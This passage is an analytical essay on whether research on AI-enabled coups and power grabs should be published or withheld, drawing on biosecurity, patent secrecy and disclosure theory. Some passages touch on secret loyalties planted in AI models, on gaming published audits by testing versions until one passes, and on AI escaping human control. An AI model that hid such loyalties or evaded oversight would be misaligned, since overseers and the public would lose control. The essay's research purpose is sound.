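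Researchers can avoid some of this by describing companies' controls instead of their leaders' motives. They could ask every major AI company the same questions, such as who can order a change to a model's instructions and who would find out, and print the answers side by side. Readers would learn which companies have weak controls without anyone speculating about which chief executives want to seize power. Companies that came out badly would still be annoyed, and their supporters might still call the comparison a political attack. If an answer revealed a weakness that somebody could exploit immediately, the researchers would have to decide whether to withhold it, and if they did, readers would wonder why that company's answer was missing.

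## How secrecy keeps newcomers and critics away

Some people who notice a gap in the published research would like to fill it, and others would like to argue that the whole field is on the wrong track. Secrecy can get in their way through four mechanisms:

- Newcomers can't read the existing work, so they don't know which questions are still open.
- They can't show anyone their own work, so they can't earn the trust that would get them access to other people's.
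- They avoid the subject because they can't tell what the secrecy norm forbids.
- Critics raise an objection and hear that the answer is in material they may not see.

Fear of saying the wrong thing and lack of access need different remedies. A list of permitted topics reassures a student who is afraid, but it doesn't help one who needs to read a private memo. Lack of access and lack of trust also reinforce each other, because newcomers need access to do the good work that would earn them access.

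Very little of the evidence concerns power grabs. Most of it comes from general research on AI strategy and from biosecurity, where people have publicly complained about these problems for years.

### Strategy work in private documents

In 2019 a commenter on a forum post about AI strategy, the study of how governments, companies and others should handle advanced AI, reported hearing that a "fair bit" of this work was happening in private. People at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, were apparently sharing it in Google Docs. The commenter guessed from the post's acknowledgements that its authors weren't part of those discussions either. So people were arguing in public for more strategy research without knowing how much already existed.

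The commenter thought outsiders could try to get into the private discussions, press the people in them to be more open, or start a separate public discussion. The commenter preferred the last option, provided there were enough people and money and no serious information hazards. Groups that work in different ways have different biases, and some important ideas, such as Bitcoin, came from informal online discussion.

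One of the post's authors agreed, and another participant thought ten active people would be enough to keep a discussion lively. A sceptic replied that prudent funders wouldn't want public strategy work, because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would spread confusion. When somebody pointed to good public strategy papers, the sceptic answered that these had come out of private discussion, so a private process could still produce good public results.

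*AI-Enabled Coups* went through private review before it was published. Publishing the finished paper solves most of the problem for readers, but less of it for people who want to join the research. Newcomers can't see which ideas the authors tried and dropped, or watch experienced researchers disagree about a draft.

A newcomer to research on power grabs can still read much more than the 2019 commenter could. FHI closed in 2024, and Forethought hopes to be its successor. In an August 2025 interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he posts basically all of his research on LessWrong, a public forum.

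### What biosecurity newcomers may discuss

A 2023 forum post by someone in the biosecurity wing of effective altruism described how caution about information hazards affected junior people. Experienced researchers disagreed about what counted as a hazard, and they couldn't always explain their reasons without spreading the hazardous information. Newcomers could best learn the unwritten rules by talking one-to-one with staff at Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, but those staff had very little time.

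One researcher quoted in the post said junior people fixated on a few ideas that seemed approved and safe to think about. People kept asking this researcher whether they were going to work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, as if there were nothing else to do. Even some experienced colleagues seemed reluctant to look further. The account relies on a handful of mostly anonymous people, so it can't show how common the problem was, but it shows how a vague rule can put people off harmless work.

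The same post gives an example of critics who can't see the answer to their objection. Some biosecurity advocates want governments to stockpile high-end respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so that is $8 billion a year before storage. A health minister could reasonably ask why ordinary masks wouldn't do. A full answer would describe the kind of pathogen that would defeat ordinary masks, and advocates are reluctant to discuss such pathogens. The minister then has to take the need on trust or refuse to pay, and an expert who thinks the threat is exaggerated has nothing to examine.

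If a researcher asks a legislature to change who controls a military AI system but won't say how the present arrangement could fail, neither legislators nor sceptical generals can evaluate the researcher's case for the change.

Danger may not be the main obstacle to openness. The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, another funder, wrote in reply to the 2023 post that much of the field's opacity had other causes, including the time it takes to write things up, relationships with possible donors, and public relations. Effective Giving could therefore become much more open without first settling any question about information hazards.

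The post praised one attempt at written rules, a guide that the biosecurity specialists Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote for reading groups and people new to the field. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs introductory courses, later adapted it for a course on pandemics, with a version dated May 2024. The guide, *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, lists topics that the two specialists consider generally safe, so that newcomers can talk with "less fear, uncertainty, and doubt". For example, participants can discuss the fact that some companies selling synthetic DNA don't screen their orders properly, but shouldn't compile a list of those companies.

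The guide makes the line easier to see, but it also shows why newcomers struggle to earn trust. It asks them to consult other people, ideally senior ones, before they publish a blog post or launch a hackathon aimed at reducing catastrophic biological risks. Those are two of the main ways newcomers become known. Someone who asks a grantmaker whether an idea is too dangerous may also worry about how the question will affect a later application. The guide reduces this worry by offering an anonymous form and naming one adviser who isn't a grantmaker in the field.

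Bakerlee and Alexanian acknowledge that caution can limit creative thinking and make it harder for new people to work out what is going on. They also expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with parts of the guide. In a reply to the 2023 post, Alexanian described some of those disagreements. Some people wanted stricter and more explicit policies. Some worried that warning newcomers about hazards would draw attention to those hazards. Others, including people who had struggled to recruit talent or win over policymakers, thought the guide could encourage too much deference and secrecy.

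As part of its argument for caution, the guide supposes that one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that it will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publicising it now would mean 30 years of exposure instead of 20, so the risk from that design would rise by half. The guide concludes that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. But half of 5% of the total is 2.5% of the total, so if the total risk were 10%, it would rise to 10.25%, not 12.5%. Publicising the design early would still increase the risk, but a newcomer deciding whether to speak would get an inflated idea of the danger.

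Biosecurity has a public guide to safe topics, written for discussion groups. In those groups, at least, newcomers are better off than they were before anyone wrote the guide down. BlueDot's version even includes the critical 2023 post in its reading list. Research on power grabs doesn't seem to have a comparable public list.

### Advice to work on something else

The best-known career advice on the subject, from 80,000 Hours, also says that for now most people should bear AI-enabled power concentration in mind instead of working on it directly. Its reasons are that the field is at an early stage, there are few jobs, there aren't yet any projects to which it would confidently direct lots of people, and badly executed work could backfire.

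Most of those reasons are unrelated to secrecy. A career adviser who sent hundreds of people into a field with a few dozen researchers would do many of them a disservice. Keeping the risk in mind is also useful in itself, especially for people at AI companies, who might otherwise support a policy without noticing that it concentrates power.

Because research on AI-enabled power grabs could backfire, people who doubt their own judgement on the subject, or who have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback, should probably work on something else. This advice is sensible for anyone about to publish a detailed account of how to take over a government, but the people who follow it may not be the ones it is meant for.

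Suppose 100 people are interested in the field and 60 of them have good judgement. If people know themselves fairly well, the advice might put off 20% of those with good judgement and 60% of the rest. That leaves 48 people with good judgement and 16 without, so the share with good judgement rises from 60% to 75%. But careful people often doubt themselves more than reckless people do. If the advice puts off half of those with good judgement and only a quarter of the rest, 30 of each remain, and the share falls to 50%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth.

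The need for feedback favours people with connections. A doctoral student in Oxford or Berkeley can probably find an adviser who knows the field. A civil servant in Nairobi may have excellent judgement about how officials respond to unlawful orders but not know whom to ask about AI. The test could also screen out critics. Someone who thinks the field worries about the wrong people or overestimates what AI can do may seem to insiders to have poor judgement.

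80,000 Hours doesn't tell everyone to stay away, though. It says that the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to work on it, and that it would be "really excited" to see more people in four areas:

- training AI systems to follow the law
- auditing them for tampering
- building AI tools that help people reason and coordinate
- developing policies that spread power over AI more widely

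The page links to a form, run by Forethought, for people who want to help. Forethought passes responses on to other researchers and can sometimes help with funding or mentorship, though it doesn't answer everyone. The page's warning may put off less confident readers before they notice this invitation.

Forethought itself has sounded more welcoming. In Filan's interview, Davidson said that Forethought was planning an open hiring round and encouraged people to apply even if they thought they lacked the skills or knowledge. He expected that there was a lot of talent Forethought didn't know about, and he saw a big danger of people ruling themselves out too early. He also said that there was "no great on-ramp" to this kind of work.

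The two messages come from nearly the same people, as Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours page, is one of Davidson's co-authors on *AI-Enabled Coups*. The messages are compatible if the warning is for people who would act alone and the invitation is for people who would work with experienced colleagues. But a hiring round helps only those who get hired and perhaps a few who get useful feedback on their applications. The other applicants have little more guidance than before on what they can safely write.

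Even the public advice about what to study is hard to combine. When Filan asked what people without a technical background could do, Davidson first suggested more detailed threat modelling, such as working out who has legal authority over buying automated military systems. 80,000 Hours is wary of that kind of work because it could be misused. The two positions are compatible, since risky work may still be worth doing. But a law student who had read both could reasonably start on the question and then not know whether to publish the answer.

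### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Critics also face pressure unrelated to dangerous information. A well-documented case comes from research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's methods weren't yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They criticised the field's most influential outlook, which they called techno-utopian, and wanted a wider range of researchers and more democratic policymaking.

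In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer described how colleagues had received the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. But some said the authors had bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars warned that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost people their funding. Cremer said the authors didn't know whether this was true, but they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over the paper.

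Several funders replied that they wouldn't punish such criticism. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and now a senior researcher at Forethought, apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to help fund critical work. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, was also interested in funding critiques. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger hadn't spoken for the organisation. The same person saw no risk or harm that should have made the authors consider withholding the paper.

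Other readers simply thought the paper was weak. One said it covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and passed over obvious replies. This reader thought funders could legitimately stop supporting someone who kept making bad arguments, but said this paper was nowhere near bad enough to justify that. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, not settle them. She added that one reviewer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had called it polemical and asked for a narrower focus and a broader comparison. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied briefly that he was on leave and hadn't read the published version, which he imagined was much better than the draft he had seen. Calling a draft polemical is ordinary criticism and doesn't imply that a reviewer wants to suppress the paper.

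It later emerged that Émile Torres, a prominent and hostile critic of the movement, had co-written an early draft. Some readers felt Cremer should have disclosed this, because reviewers might have been reacting to Torres. Cremer replied that the paper had changed completely since then, and that the people described in the post hadn't known about Torres's involvement. If so, they weren't reacting to Torres. Cremer also said the collaboration ended partly because readers might dismiss the arguments because of Torres's name.

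Outsiders have heard only Cremer's account of the private conversations, since Cremer didn't name the people who had tried to stop the paper. The funders' replies don't contradict that account, because senior scholars can discourage a paper when they expect funders to be angry, even if the funders wouldn't be. Cremer later said that people in the movement had so far been kind since publication, which suggests a chilling effect that came more from fear than from punishment.

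A public promise from funders helps but may not be enough. Critics writing on the same forum in 2023 said they found such promises hard to trust when so few deep critiques seemed to get funding and grantmakers had such similar backgrounds and opinions. A more sympathetic commenter had pointed out that FHI, where one of the authors worked, had received a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants. That is some evidence against a blacklist, but FHI had dozens of researchers, so we can learn little from its funding about the prospects of a critic without an institution.

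*Democratising Risk* doesn't seem to have raised a serious information hazard. Even a commenter who insisted that some ideas, such as ways to make bioweapons, are too dangerous to spread didn't think this applied to the paper. The pressure Cremer described was about money and reputation. The case shows that people in a closely related field, with some of the same funders, may want a paper withheld even when its findings aren't dangerous.

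An author who is asked to withhold something can often tell these reasons apart by finding out what change would satisfy the objector. If the concern is dangerous information, removing a method or a specific weakness should help, and it shouldn't matter who wrote the paper. If the concern is funding or reputation, the objector may want changes that wouldn't make a dangerous passage safer, such as a gentler tone, no criticism of named people, or a different institution on the title page.

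The test can give an unclear answer in research on power grabs. The objection "This paper will anger the company's leadership" could mean that the leaders would fight a useful safeguard, or that they would stop talking to the author's employer. Both could be true, and a gentler tone might help with both. The author should at least ask which safeguard is at risk and how the paper would endanger it, because an objector who can't answer is probably protecting a relationship.

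### Evidence from mice and patents

Most of these accounts are anecdotes, and people who leave a field quietly rarely write about it. Economists have better data on what happens to research when access becomes easier or the law imposes secrecy, though only in science and technology.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied mice genetically engineered for medical research. DuPont held patents on two of the engineering methods, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use them had to obtain costly licences and report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the NIH that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee for the mouse.

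The researchers linked 2,171 kinds of engineered mice to scientific papers published between 1987 and 1998. Scientists who use a mouse usually cite the paper that first described it, so citations give a rough record of who used each mouse and for what. The researchers then compared the change in citations for Cre-lox and Onco mice with the change for mice made by methods the agreements didn't cover. This comparison controls for trends that affected all mouse research, such as a general increase in funding.

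Easier access brought in new people and new topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), newcomers wrote most of the additional papers citing Cre-lox and Onco mice, and many worked at institutions that hadn't used those mice before. The papers also had keywords that were new to research on the mice. Such keywords normally become rarer as a type of mouse gets older and scientists repeat similar work. They did for mice made with the ordinary "knock-out" method, but they became more common for the Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements. Scientists also didn't seem to create fewer new mice with the two methods, even though openness could have made inventing them less rewarding.

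The closest evidence on the effects of secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions, and the government lifted nearly all of them at the end of the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found that affected firms moved their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some firms temporarily stopped patenting altogether. Gross writes in a summary that the shift was strongest among firms outside the wartime research effort.

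Secrecy also seems to have slowed later work that built on the inventions. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had generally stayed hidden for longer. The difference could partly reflect the inventions themselves, but it fits Gross's broader finding that other inventors were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time.

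The evidence about newcomers is less certain. Gross's *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the first version of the study, reported that secrecy appeared to have reduced entry into patenting. Gross's later summary doesn't list this among its three main findings, so it deserves less weight than the evidence that existing firms moved away. Gross also found that the policy was effective at keeping the technology out of the public domain, as the government wanted, where an enemy might have used some of it.

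Neither study is a close match for policy analysis. The mouse licences weren't secret and anyone could read the papers about the mice, so Murray and colleagues measured the effect of cheaper access, not of disclosure. Biologists also can't do the experiment without the mouse, whereas a political scientist who can't read a private memo about coups can still work from history books, laws and the public report. Secrecy is therefore probably less damaging to political research than the mouse study would suggest.

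In other ways, secrecy does more damage in power-grab research than in those earlier cases. A biologist who couldn't afford one mouse could build a career on another, while a newcomer to power-grab research has only a handful of organisations to impress. The wartime inventors received an official order telling them what they couldn't disclose, but a researcher who faces only an informal norm has to guess, and may avoid more than necessary.

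Both studies also count research without measuring whether it was dangerous. It was almost certainly good that more people took mouse research in unexpected directions, but the same might not be true of research on coups, where some of those directions are what the secrecy is supposed to prevent. The studies therefore support the claim that barriers keep people out and narrow the range of topics, but they can't show how open this field should be.

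The most useful finding for power-grab research may be that firms were still avoiding the affected fields about 15 years after the government had lifted the wartime orders. Firms and individuals may behave differently, and the war changed much else. Still, publishing a withheld paper later, which defenders of withholding often point out is possible, won't necessarily bring back a student who has already chosen another career.

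### Whether a small, careful field does less harm

Someone who favors caution could accept all of this and still prefer a small field. Each additional person who thinks about how to seize power could leak something, publish something foolish, or turn out to be untrustworthy. A dozen careful researchers might do less harm than a hundred enthusiasts who each want to publish a new route to a coup. Bakerlee and Alexanian worry that well-meaning discussion groups could end up doing most of the brainstorming about catastrophic biological threats. They also advise against such brainstorming in small groups of trusted people, partly because it is very hard to tell who is trustworthy.

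This is a good reason not to invite everybody to invent new threats, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of other work. Bakerlee and Alexanian think most of the important biosecurity work needs little or no contact with information hazards. The same may be true of research on power grabs. Someone can draft a rule about who may change an AI model's instructions, or test whether an audit finds a loyalty planted in a model, without seeing a list of the weakest institutions in their country. The field could let many people do that work and restrict a few documents to a small group.

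A small field can still be careless, especially if its members trust one another and nobody outside can see their mistakes. Written guidance and someone to answer questions can help a larger field stay careful. Growth does make care harder, because experienced people have limited time to teach. This is a reason to grow slowly and to write down the guidance that newcomers would otherwise have to get from them in conversation.

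Keeping people out of the field also doesn't stop them from thinking about the subject. In 2019 the commenter who couldn't read the private strategy documents wanted to start a separate public discussion. Someone who did the same for power grabs today could read *AI-Enabled Coups* and post on a public forum, but would have no access to whatever insiders have learned about what to leave out. A retired judge can write about how courts would respond to an AI-enabled coup without the field's help, but is more likely to omit a dangerous detail if someone in the field is willing to read the draft.

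## Weighing the costs of secrecy against the harm of publication

Researchers writing about power grabs have to decide which details to include, as do experienced researchers reviewing an outsider's draft. The decision depends on whether the costs of secrecy outweigh the harm publication could do for that particular document, so it helps to write the comparison down.

### A formula, and two invented documents

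An author should publish if

D + E + N + T > M

where:

- D is the gain to defenders, meaning the expected harm avoided because publication helps someone strengthen a safeguard.
- E is the value of the errors that readers correct.
- N is the value of the work that new contributors go on to do.
- T is the value of public trust, which can be negative, since people who learn more about an institution sometimes trust it less.
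- M is the expected added harm from misuse: the increase in the chance of a successful power grab, multiplied by the harm it would do.

Every term measures the difference between publishing and withholding. If legislators would act on the same warning in a private briefing, D includes only what publication would add to their response. If a plotter would have had the idea anyway, publication adds nothing to M, even if the plot would be catastrophic.

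Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful power grab does 100,000 units of harm, so raising its chance by 1 in 10,000 adds 10 units of expected harm. Suppose also that there are two documents: a general account of institutional checks that are weak in many countries, and a detailed plan for getting past the checks in one institution.

| Term | General account | Operational plan |
|---|---|---|
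| D, gain to defenders | 30 | 5 |
| E, corrected errors | 10 | 15 |
| N, new contributors | 8 | 3 |
| T, public trust | 2 | 2 |
| Total benefit | 50 | 25 |
| M, added harm from misuse | 10 | 200 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

The general account is worth publishing mainly because a plotter would learn so little from it. Even if every legislator ignored it and D fell to zero, the remaining 20 units would still exceed the 10 units of harm. But if it raised the chance of a power grab by 6 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, M would be 60 and the author should withhold it. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so even a careful author could easily make the wrong decision.

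The plan fails because of M. E, N and T, which stand for most of the costs of secrecy, add up to 20 units for each document, but the decisions are opposite. Even if those three terms were five times as large, the total benefit of publishing the plan would be 105 units, well below 200.

Two other changes could reverse the decision on the plan. If likely plotters already know nearly all of it, M might fall to 20 units and publication would narrowly pass. Or the few officials who could fix the weakness might ignore private warnings and act only under public pressure. Publication would then pass only if D exceeded 180 units, meaning that it lowered the chance of a power grab by more than 18 in 10,000 compared with a private warning.

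The formula misses the cumulative effects of secrecy because it is applied to one document at a time. Withholding one paper deters few newcomers and arouses little suspicion, but routinely withholding papers may do a lot of both. Authors who each apply the formula honestly could therefore keep more secret than the field as a whole should. The formula also doesn't address whether a gatekeeper who gets the right answer has the legitimacy to decide for everyone else.

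### Whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied what determines the sizes of D and M. They chose to leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public control over science, so they presented their framework as one input to a decision. They also considered only deliberate misuse.

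How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway, on their own or from one another, and on whether they can use it. To use it, they have to come across the work and understand it, and they may also need a lot of money and further knowledge. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply an idea but not to come up with it.

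Defenders gain little from publication if they already knew about the danger or can't understand the research. They gain more if publication brings in people to work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if the solution can spread easily.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, since a field will publish everything if everyone in it expects to be scooped.

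The framework explains why computer security favours disclosure. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to millions of machines. Flaws are also relatively easy to find, so attackers may well find them without help.

In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

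AI researchers had nevertheless borrowed much of their thinking about publication from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that people commonly wait before disclosing a software flaw.

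Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with computer security misleading because AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

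Weak political institutions mostly take longer to fix than software. A constitutional amendment can take years, and it protects only the country that adopts it. But some safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs are software, or close to it. An AI company can, if it wants to, change who may alter a model's instructions in an afternoon. When a safeguard like this has a weakness, it makes sense to privately warn those who can fix it and publish after a short delay, as in computer security.

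Anthropic applied the same idea in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to an AI model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, argues that this is relevant to preventing coups because some routes to a coup depend on defenders being slower than attackers.

It is less clear who is in the Goldilocks zone for a power grab. Heads of state and chief executives of AI companies probably need no help with general ideas, so they may be above it, which would make M small. An ambitious deputy might be inside it. A lone extremist is probably below it for now, but capable AI could supply the planning and labour they lack. AI could also let any of these people find the ideas without reading the research, which would make withholding the research less effective.

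Research on safeguards can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model its makers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the makers filtered Grover's articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Someone planting a secret loyalty in an AI model could use a published audit in a similar way, testing versions until one passed.

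### Who the defenders are

The value of D depends on who can strengthen a safeguard and whether they need publication to do it. Private briefings, which seem to give defenders the information without the publicity, work much better for some defenders than for others.

After a private briefing, legislators can question an official or start drafting a law. But most laws need the votes of people who weren't at the briefing, and a legislator who can't tell them why the law is necessary will struggle to get those votes. Publishing a general account and briefing legislators privately on the details would often be more useful than doing either alone.

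Courts can do even less with a private warning. Judges rule on cases that somebody brings, using evidence the parties present. A researcher can't properly warn a judge in private about how a future defendant might seize power. Some courts hear secret evidence in closed session, but somebody still has to know enough to bring the case.

Staff at AI companies may be the best audience for a briefing. Davidson pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that hundreds of people help to develop a leading model, so anyone who tampered with it for their own benefit would risk being noticed and reported. Staff can also fix many weaknesses themselves. But a briefing that reaches enough of them to provide a check may not stay private. By Conjecture's arithmetic, a group of 500 people who are each 99% reliable would almost certainly leak something. Davidson also worries that AI systems will replace these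 employees, which would remove the check.

Voters can remove a leader who is weakening the checks on power, and they can protest or refuse to cooperate if a leader goes further, but researchers can't brief them privately. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, Hadshar thinks the most promising interventions are broad ones that strengthen checks and balances and society's ability to work out what is going on. A field that relied on private briefings would do little to strengthen that ability.

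Forethought's advice on sharing was written for AI companies but applies fairly well to researchers. Forethought would ideally like companies to publish everything about their models' capabilities, uses and safeguards. Where that is unsafe, it wants them to inform a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors should have enough access to judge whether the redactions are appropriate.

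Forethought also warns strongly against giving a dangerous AI capability to only one actor. By the same reasoning, telling only the person who runs a weak institution about its weakness could be worse than telling nobody. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that restricting access generally concentrates power, but cautions that for some risks, such as biological ones, openness may still favour the attacker.

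### Kantrowitz's case for openness

The formula treats the costs of secrecy as fixed, but Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay about military technology, that they grow. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that it also informs adversaries, but thought that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy would gain more from openness than its adversaries would.

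Part of his argument is that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anybody powerful. A "cherished" error is one that powerful people want to keep for the sake of money, politics or prestige. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and meetings, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight inside the organisation, which the more powerful side tends to win. A small field with few funders could easily develop cherished errors, such as a favourite forecast that has brought in grants.

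The other part concerns corruption. Secrecy lets people hide waste and failure, and colleagues who see them get away with it learn to do the same. Because this takes time to spread, Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work well in an emergency, when a new organisation still has the habits of the open institutions its staff came from. He was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with a mature secrecy system.

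Kantrowitz thought that submarine positions should obviously stay secret and that designs for missile decoys needed careful guarding. For the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s, he proposed open research programmes, separate from the classified ones, to study the underlying science. The public could then judge whether missile defence was feasible without seeing the decoy designs. The equivalent for power grabs would be public research on how institutional checks fail, done by people who have never seen the withheld documents and so can't leak them.

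Kantrowitz supported this proposal with an argument from cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians, partly because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. He pointed out that this could happen only if those countries' secret programmes had missed something a few outsiders could find, in which case the NSA could be missing things too.

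The essay offers little evidence. Kantrowitz noted that technology developed fastest in open societies during the Industrial Revolution, but those societies also differed from others in many other ways. He did acknowledge that scientists are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing, just as people whose status comes from access to secrets are biased against it.

A largely sympathetic review on the Effective Altruism Forum added that the benefits of secrecy arrive quickly and are easy to see, while the costs build up slowly and are hard to notice from inside. Early successes may therefore lead an organisation to stay secretive long after the costs exceed the benefits. The reviewer suggested using secrecy rarely and briefly, but was unsure whether Kantrowitz was right, partly because he gave so few examples and partly because private companies routinely develop products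 in secret without failing.

### The reply from organisations that last

The best reply came from a commenter on the review who works on biological risks. The commenter agreed that secrecy has the costs Kantrowitz described, but didn't think that listing them shows how much secrecy to have. Similarly, most people value personal freedom and can easily imagine how psychiatric detention might go wrong, but that doesn't tell them how many patients a hospital should detain.

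Secret organisations seem to have done better than Kantrowitz's theory would predict. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and one commenter saw no sign that they were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. Early nuclear physicists agreed to limit what they published, which may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. Publicity has also backfired, as when al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

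The dispute is largely about whether the costs of secrecy grow over time. If they do, secrecy eventually stops being worthwhile, whatever its early benefits, but if they stay roughly constant, it remains worthwhile for as long as its benefits are larger. The reviewer agreed that this was probably the main uncertainty. The commenter thought that anyone who claims the costs grow should have to show that they do, but admitted that the evidence is unclear, since an agency's budget may have risen while secrecy was making the agency less effective.

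The reply refutes the claim that secrecy always ruins an organisation, but it is weaker as a defence of secrecy in research on power grabs. A government agency can survive for decades without being good at its job, and it can hide its failures while its successes eventually come out. Unlike a dozen people writing about coups, the NSA also has thousands of specialists who can check one another's work, and they have a clear test of success in whether they break a code.

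The commenter favoured releasing information in whatever way helps good actors most relative to bad ones. Often that means telling everyone, because there are no serious bad actors or the bad actors already know. In other cases it means telling defenders first, or only them. This approach is close to the formula above, and the author still has to make the same difficult estimates.

### Leake's call for silence and Kokotajlo's change of mind

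Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the AI alignment group Orthogonal, wanted much more secrecy than this. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) urged researchers to share ideas about AI only in private with trusted alignment researchers. Because no good system for this existed, Leake suggested that they keep their ideas to themselves for the time being.

Far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, and they have more money, so an idea that helps both groups may do more for capabilities than for safety. Leake therefore thinks researchers should ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, not just whether it helps alignment. They should ask this even about ideas that are already public, because drawing attention to them can still do harm. Leake later explained that the post was partly meant to make people consider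 whether to share their ideas, which many weren't doing at all.

In reply, one reader estimated that if more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10%. By this reasoning, silence would do far more harm than good if it slowed safety research by half. Another reader objected that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size. For example, training models on human feedback, which began as alignment research, helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a useful product.

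Leake's argument applies poorly to power grabs in one respect, because most readers would lose from a coup. But Leake also worries that publicising the power of AI will inspire some people to build it, and that one success would be enough to cause a disaster. That worry does apply, because a single successful plotter can end a democracy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, used to think that open development of advanced AI would cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. In April 2025 Kokotajlo announced a change of mind and argued that training such AI in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. If only a few people inside a company know what its AI can do, few experts can notice if it is escaping human control. Those few people also get a chance to take power before anyone outside knows to stop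 them.

Leake and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to, because they have different information in mind. Leake wants to withhold ideas that would help someone build more powerful AI. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what companies have already built and how they are controlling it. A company could announce that its model can do the work of its research staff without explaining how it trained the model. Similarly, researchers on power grabs can often report that a check is weak and who could strengthen it without explaining how to get past it.

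### Counting only one side as speculative

The costs of secrecy are uncertain, though people who favour openness sometimes treat them as facts and the harm of publication as speculation. They point out that nobody has shown that a paper on AI-enabled coups ever helped a plotter, whereas withholding a paper certainly takes away readers. But losing readers only matters if one of them would have found a mistake, the author would have corrected it, and the correction would have changed what somebody did, and each of these steps is uncertain.

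The benefit may also be smaller than supporters of openness expect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot in which none of ten published alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Papers also can't cite checks made after they appear, so others may have checked these ten later. Still, the pilot suggests that publication often brings less scrutiny than authors like to think.

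The lack of evidence for misuse isn't very reassuring, because a risk can be too dangerous to measure directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem for biological and chemical weapons. A study of how much AI helps people make a weapon could break the law or spread dangerous information, so researchers often test harmless tasks instead. Governments classify much of the other relevant data. The size of the risk therefore remains very uncertain. Power grabs are at least as hard to study, and anyone who used a published paper to plan one probably wouldn't disclose it.

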